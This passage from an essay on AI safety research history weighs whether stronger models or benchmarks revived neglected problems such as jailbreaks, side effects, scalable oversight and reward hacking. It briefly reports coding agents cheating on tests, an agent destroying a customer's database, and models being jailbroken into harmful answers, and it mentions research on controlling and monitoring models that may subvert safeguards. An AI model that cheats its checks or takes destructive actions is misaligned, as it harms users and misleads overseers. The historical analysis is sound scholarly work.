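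However, an older research community was not enough to produce rapid growth, since both problems still attracted far less research than adversarial examples. Most people who worked on adversarial examples came from image recognition rather than the older field of spam and malware. They inherited image recognition's datasets and its habit of competing on benchmark scores.

### From pictures to jailbreaks

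Language models gave these researchers a new target. A jailbreak is a text that gets a model to produce something its developer has trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how the field moved from altered pictures to jailbreaks and related attacks, and argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate:

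| | Altered pictures | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Success means | A wrong label | A harmful answer, which a person or another model has to judge |
| Limit on the attacker | A fixed one, such as 8/255 | No meaningful limit |
| Strongest attacks | Software follows the gradient | People often write them by hand |
| System under test | A public model that stays the same | Often a private product that changes without notice |

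If researchers mainly chose problems that were easy to score, they had little reason to leave the image problem, which still had free data, a leaderboard and a best score of only 74%. Many left anyway for a subject with worse measurements, once there were widely used systems that could give dangerous answers. This is better evidence for the capability explanation than anything in the earlier history of adversarial examples. Rando and colleagues include a view close to this explanation among the objections to their position, that the field has simply stopped solving toy problems and started on real ones.

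Researchers still used benchmarks after the move. By 2024 they had published standard sets of harmful requests, with a language model as the judge, so new attacks and defences could again be scored automatically. These scores are less reliable than the earlier ones. Some judges count even a harmless answer as a successful attack if it isn't a refusal. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss the harmful answers that the judge misses. Rando and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to understand these attacks scientifically return to narrow, exactly defined problems.

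It is unclear whether robustness has shrunk as a share of safety research. Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters held about 40% of the papers in their map, but that figure predates the rise of chatbots and covers the whole period, so it doesn't show change over time. Silva and Oduro's newer count leaves out image classifiers. Work on altered images has probably lost share as other topics have grown, but if jailbreaks count as robustness, robustness's overall share may not have fallen.

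Safe exploration is still studied in robotics, where *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* presents another suite, safe-control-gym, for comparing methods from control engineering and reinforcement learning. Altered images have become a practical concern again because many language models now accept image input. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that no existing defence for these systems is at once scalable, provably sound and robust in practice.

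## Whether capability, benchmarks or something else revived the neglected problems

The two explanations make different predictions only where a problem had a good benchmark but weak systems, or capable systems but no benchmark. The table applies this test to the five problems, using adversarial examples and jailbreaks to represent robustness. Some problems have more than one row because their circumstances changed.

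| Problem and period | Good benchmark? | Capable systems? | Uptake | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, 2014–2020 | Yes | Yes | Thousands of papers | Neither |
| Jailbreaks, before 2024 | No | Yes | Many researchers switched to them | Capability |
| Safe exploration, before Safety Gym | No | Yes, in simulation | A small but growing literature | Neither |
| Side effects, 2017–2022 | Yes, if simple tests count | No | Probably dozens of papers | Capability |
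| Side effects, since 2024 | Yes | Yes | Several new tests in 2026 | Neither |
| Reward hacking in game agents, 2016–2020 | No | Yes, for simple cases | Scattered reports | Benchmarks |
| Reward hacking in text summarisers, 2018–2021 | No | Partly | A few papers | Benchmarks |
| Reward hacking in coding agents, 2025 | Only late in the year | Yes | Reports, then tests within months | Capability |
| Scalable oversight, before 2020 | No | No | Theory and a few small experiments | Neither |
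| Scalable oversight, since 2022 | Partly, using exam questions written for other purposes | Yes | A real literature | Neither |

Half of the rows fit both explanations about equally well. The other half also rule out two simple ways of combining them. If research needed both a benchmark and capable systems, few people would have worked on jailbreaks before standard tests existed. If either one were enough, the SafeLife benchmark and OpenAI's 2016 demonstration of a boat-racing agent exploiting its reward function would both have attracted more researchers.

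Before 2022, researchers mostly passed over visible failures that had no standard test, but they took them up quickly afterwards. The coding agents of 2025 were far more capable than the boat, but companies were also selling them, outsiders could run them, and safety research had much more money. Any of these differences could have helped to revive the neglected problems.

### Safety researchers helped build the stronger models

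At OpenAI, safety research was part of the reason stronger systems were built. This complicates the capability explanation, which is simplest if those systems arrived for unrelated reasons and safety researchers then found them useful.

In 2017 a team under Dario Amodei used people's judgements to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. According to *Empire of AI* (2025), journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei wanted to move beyond such toy problems but found GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, too limited. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". His safety researchers joined the work on GPT-2 and trained larger and larger models.

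Amodei gave the same reason in a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders. He called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because existing models "weren't smart enough" for it. Another co-founder said the safety team also studied scaling because good forecasts of AI progress would help people take the team's concerns seriously.

Safety was one of several motives for scaling up GPT-3. Amodei wanted to train it on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Hao reports that colleagues supported him for other reasons, such as testing a theory about scale or raising the company's profile. Some OpenAI researchers would have preferred to scale up more gradually.

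*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, by Paul Christiano, describes an early attempt to use RLHF on language. In mid-2017, Alec Radford, who later developed GPT-1, helped Christiano build a prototype on an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, but the team completed its first RLHF project on language in 2019, in parallel with GPT-2.

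This history strengthens the capability explanation in one respect. Amodei made his remark to Hao before the revival, so the later success of language models could not have influenced it. Christiano wrote about the prototype only in 2023, but it is a specific case of researchers trying an idea on a weak system and putting it aside.

The same history makes the timing of the revival weaker evidence that stronger models caused it. Inside OpenAI, interest in learning from human judgement came first and contributed to both the stronger models and the research on them. For university researchers who had no part in building GPT-3, however, strong language models were an outside development.

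### What the stronger models cost

Some members of the safety community think this strategy did more harm than good. They argue that Amodei's group sped up AI development by years without achieving enough in safety to justify it. Google had invented the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, but its leaders did not invest heavily in scaling until ChatGPT alarmed them. Hao likewise concludes that no other company or investor put comparable sums into scaling before ChatGPT, which undermines the argument that somebody else would soon have done so.

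*Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Hao's book, lists scaling laws, code generation and RLHF among the safety projects that later brought OpenAI commercial success. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. Hao writes that many people who feared an AI catastrophe felt OpenAI had turned their work against its intended purpose.

Christiano disagrees about the size of the effect. His self-described wild guess was that his own work from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought transformative systems closer by perhaps a few days. One commenter on his post estimated that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

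Their disagreement depends on what made ChatGPT successful. Christiano replied that people had underestimated how good language models already were, and that ChatGPT gave them a convenient way to use one. He thought that ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have noticed the models' abilities before long anyway. The commenter argued that, apart from Anthropic, no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up RLHF between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

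Anthropic acknowledged the trade-off in its 2023 statement of its views on safety. If safety research needs large models, safety researchers may speed up the release of dangerous technology, but if they are too cautious, they may work only on systems far behind the best. The company says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for research, then offered it to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

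Whether the safety knowledge gained from stronger models justified building them depends partly on why the problems were neglected. If researchers could not have learned much about reward hacking or oversight from weak models, they needed stronger ones to gain that knowledge. If the problems mainly lacked good tests, researchers could have built tests for the models they already had. Amodei's company benefits if people believe the capability explanation, and critics who want slower development have a reason to doubt it.

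### Products, money and access

RLHF became part of commercial products at about the time the neglected problems revived. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, using requests that customers had sent to the model. In April 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues) described an assistant that Anthropic had trained with it. By the end of 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all used it in their main chat models. A company that trains its product on a learned reward has a commercial reason to care when the model exploits that reward.

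Commercial need came too late to start this research. Researchers had reported over-optimised summaries in 2020, and Gao and colleagues published their formulas in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. Commercial need could still explain why so many more people took up the research afterwards.

Christiano suggests another way RLHF could have revived interest in its own failures. Before 2017, he writes, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in the deeper problems it would run into. Arguments that RLHF would fail to fix some problem persuaded few people before anyone had built RLHF or observed the problem. On this account, researchers took up the harder problems partly because somebody had solved an easier one. Stronger models helped solve the easier problem, but so did several years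 of engineering.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Work on safety and reliability made up 255 of the 1,272 corporate papers (20%) and 438 of the 3,140 academic ones (14%). The corporate safety work concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Research on the safety of agents was absent, although companies were already selling many applications built on agents. So a commercial boom did not immediately produce published research on the failures of the new products.

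Money for safety research also increased. According to *Gods and Demons*, funding from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most useful ways to do good, exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half as much over the previous seven years. Most of the increase came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by a Facebook co-founder and his wife, and from the fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Hao writes that the movement's growth brought new staff to Anthropic and to OpenAI's safety teams.

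These donations were partly a response to capability. Hao says that the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 convinced more people that the danger was urgent, which attracted money, and that the money then attracted more people. Companies then invested too, and by September 2023 Anthropic had raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon (Fortune, 2023), though a company that trains large models spends only part of such a sum on safety research.

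If money and staff were the main cause, theoretical work should have grown too, since theorists also need funding. The conference papers classified by Silva and Oduro suggest that it hardly did. Agent foundations, the most theoretical part of the field, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The yearly totals imply that the number of these papers rose only from about six to about eight. Over the same period, papers on robustness, defences, control of capabilities and threat modelling increased from about six to about 770.

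The comparison has weaknesses. The early shares are unstable because there were only 34 safety papers in 2020. Theorists often publish on forums, and donors may have preferred experiments. But a general increase in funding would not by itself produce such a lopsided result. Silva and Oduro link the growth of red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards to the release of chat models.

Large companies did not necessarily give their safety teams much computing power either. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that OpenAI's superalignment team received about 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware, and that OpenAI later dissolved the team. Its job was to prevent AI from disempowering or even destroying humanity, so it was among the groups most directly concerned with overseeing systems stronger than people.

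Public access is harder to separate from capability. OpenAI let outside developers use GPT-3 over the internet from June 2020 and released ChatGPT to the general public in November 2022. In 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, which researchers could download and retrain. Each release made a strong model available to people who could not have built one. A model that stayed inside a company would have been just as capable, but few outsiders could have studied its failures.

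### Harm to users

Failures that hurt people attract attention, but the earliest well-documented harms had little to do with the neglected problems. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) cites work on discrimination in computer vision (2018), toxic text from language models (2020) and models that leaked their training data (2021). Those harms help to explain research on bias, toxicity and privacy, but they would not obviously lead anyone to study an agent that cheats on its tests.

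Side effects are the neglected problem that harm to users most plausibly revived. The Replit agent destroyed a customer's records in July 2025, and the main tests for collateral damage appeared in 2026. But AppWorld already included a check for unexpected changes in 2024, so researchers had noticed the problem before the best-known accident. The accident may have persuaded more of them that the problem deserved its own test.

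Harm explains less about the work on reward hacking, because researchers were studying it in summarising models and small simulations well before it did much harm. Harm explains almost nothing about the work on scalable oversight, since Amodei, Christiano and others proposed debate and amplification in 2018, and the 2022 experiments followed from that agenda rather than from an accident.

Products, money, access and harm all depend partly on capability. Nobody could have sold the boat agent as an assistant, and it had no access to a customer's database. But the capability explanation was originally only about what researchers could study, and a defender who counts all four as ways in which stronger systems revived the research stretches it well beyond that claim. A system can be good enough to study and still too weak to sell. If researchers respond mainly to products and accidents, they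 may neglect a problem they could have studied years earlier.

### A count of 521 safety contributions

An analysis posted on an AI safety forum in September 2026 tries to measure directly how much safety research depends on capability. It covers 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, collected from three annual reviews of the field. A language model, GPT-5.6-sol, scored how far the main result of each depended on a frontier model. It could score 477 of them:

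| Score | Meaning | Contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result needed no AI model | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | A model behind the frontier was enough | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models improved the work, but weaker ones also showed the main result | 157 | 32.9% |
| 4 | The result needed a frontier model | 13 | 2.7% |

64.4% of the contributions needed no model or only a weaker one. Even among the most cited quarter, only 7.3% needed a frontier model, although stronger models helped with nearly half of them.

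The results vary widely by subject. All 43 theoretical contributions had a score of 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Amodei similarly told Patel in 2023 that interpretability might be the one area where researchers had made a lot of progress without frontier models. The share that needed a frontier model was highest, at 8.9%, in research on controlling and monitoring models that may be untrustworthy, where it's hard to test a safeguard on a model too weak to try to subvert it.

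The scores are rough. The analyst checked ten by hand and agreed exactly with the model on five. The other five differed by one level, and in four of those the model gave the higher score. None of the ten involved a score of 4, so the check is little evidence of accuracy in the rarest category. The analyst also rescored 100 contributions with instructions that favoured finding dependence on a frontier model, and the share with a score of 4 rose only to 5%. The finding that few contributions needed a frontier model is therefore fairly robust, but the line between scores of 2 and 3 is less certain.

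A more serious limitation is that the dataset contains only research that somebody managed to do. If a model was too weak for an experiment, there was usually no paper to score. Christiano, for example, put his 2017 prototype aside, and it produced no result that an annual review could list. The dataset also misses unpublished work inside AI companies, where researchers are most likely to need frontier models.

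### Thresholds and the moving frontier

A low dependence on the frontier is compatible with the capability explanation, because the frontier moves and a capability threshold does not. Suppose an experiment needs a model with an ability of at least 100 on some fixed scale. With invented figures for the models of each year, its status changes as follows:

| Year | Best model | Best freely available model | Status of the experiment |
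|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5 | 5 | Impossible |
| 2022 | 100 | 40 | Needs a frontier model |
| 2024 | 400 | 150 | A weaker model is enough |

The experiment is the same in every row. A researcher who ran it in 2024 would get a score of 2, although nobody could have run it in 2016. One real contribution with a score of 2 tested a robustness method on ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, and on Llama-2-7B-chat, a chat model from 2023. Neither model was near the frontier by 2024, but only ResNet-50 existed when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in 2016.

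The capability explanation depends on how many of these contributions researchers could have made with the systems of 2016. Only the 59 that needed no model clearly qualify. Some of the 248 with a score of 2 probably do too, but others depend on chat models that did not exist until years later, and the analysis doesn't separate the two groups.

Its results over time are more informative. Among contributions from before 2023, 88.0% had a score of 1 or 2. That share fell to 61.3% in 2023 and then changed little, staying below 65% through 2025, while the best models improved greatly. The share of contributions that needed frontier models fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025.

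If many experiments needed a model above some fixed level of capability, and language models passed that level around 2022, one would expect a single drop followed by a plateau. Once several models were good enough, further progress at the frontier made less difference. The analyst also suggests the arrival of capable chat models explains the drop.

The older contributions are in the dataset only because a review from 2023 or later listed them, so they may not be typical of their time. The drop also coincides with the spread of public access to models, and a threshold in availability would produce much the same drop as a threshold in ability. Of 330 contributions for which the analyst could determine what kind of models the researchers used, 90% used at least one model with freely downloadable weights, and only 1.8% relied entirely on a company's unreleased models.

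### How stronger models make benchmarks possible

On a combined view, capability makes a benchmark possible, and the benchmark then spreads work on the problem. Hendrycks and Woodside hint at this in their Center for AI Safety essay when they advise keeping benchmark ideas in reserve until an advance makes one "suddenly feasible". They also warn that most such ideas will be either not good or not yet ready. They were advising benchmark designers, though, and did not present this as a history of the field.

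Stronger systems can make a benchmark possible by revealing failures to test for. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170, or 81%, test only for risks that their designers defined in advance. Designers have to know about a failure before they can build a test of this kind. Coding agents fit this sequence well. Reports of cheating appeared in early 2025, dedicated tests followed later that year, and larger experiments then used those tests.

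Stronger language models can now also score free-form answers cheaply, if not always reliably. In 2016, a researcher with thousands of these answers to score had to pay people, which Hendrycks and Woodside consider a serious barrier to a benchmark's success. The forum analysis found that stronger models often did the routine work of scoring and sorting answers and generating data. Yu and colleagues found only two benchmarks that could reveal entirely unforeseen behaviour, and one of them relied on a language model to write the questions.

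This second route makes the two explanations hard to separate. People who say that scalable oversight lacked an automatic score may be describing the same problem as people who say it lacked capable models, which is that no machine could read an argument.

Machine translation offers a partial precedent. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh et al., 2026) notes that researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997. Statistical methods led the benchmarks until the mid-2010s, when more data, faster computers and better training allowed neural networks to overtake them. The benchmarks then helped to establish neural translation as the better approach. As with SafeLife, the test existed before the capability. But translation was a popular problem throughout, and only the method was neglected, so the precedent doesn't show that a benchmark can revive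 interest in a problem.

Side effects fit the combined view least well. SafeLife and the gridworlds came before capable agents, and when capable agents arrived, researchers mostly built new tests instead of returning to the old ones. A defender could plausibly reply that the early benchmarks came too soon to represent the real problem, but this makes the combined view flexible enough to be hard to refute, like each of the simpler explanations.

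A stricter version would predict that capability determines when the first reports of a failure appear, and that benchmarks determine how quickly researchers produce and compare remedies. It would be wrong about benchmarks if remedies for cheating by coding agents multiplied before any common test existed, or if a good test came out and the number of remedies did not change.

The combined view also implies that some neglected problems would revive more than others. Lotfi and colleagues argue that whether a machine can perform a task is usually a matter of fact, while people have to decide together what counts as safe or aligned. Some forms of the neglected problems avoid this difficulty. For example, a designer can plant a faulty test and see whether a coding agent exploits it, or compare a database before and after an agent's work. Even with a much stronger model, there is no comparable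 way to check whether a debate led a judge to the truth on a question that no expert can settle.
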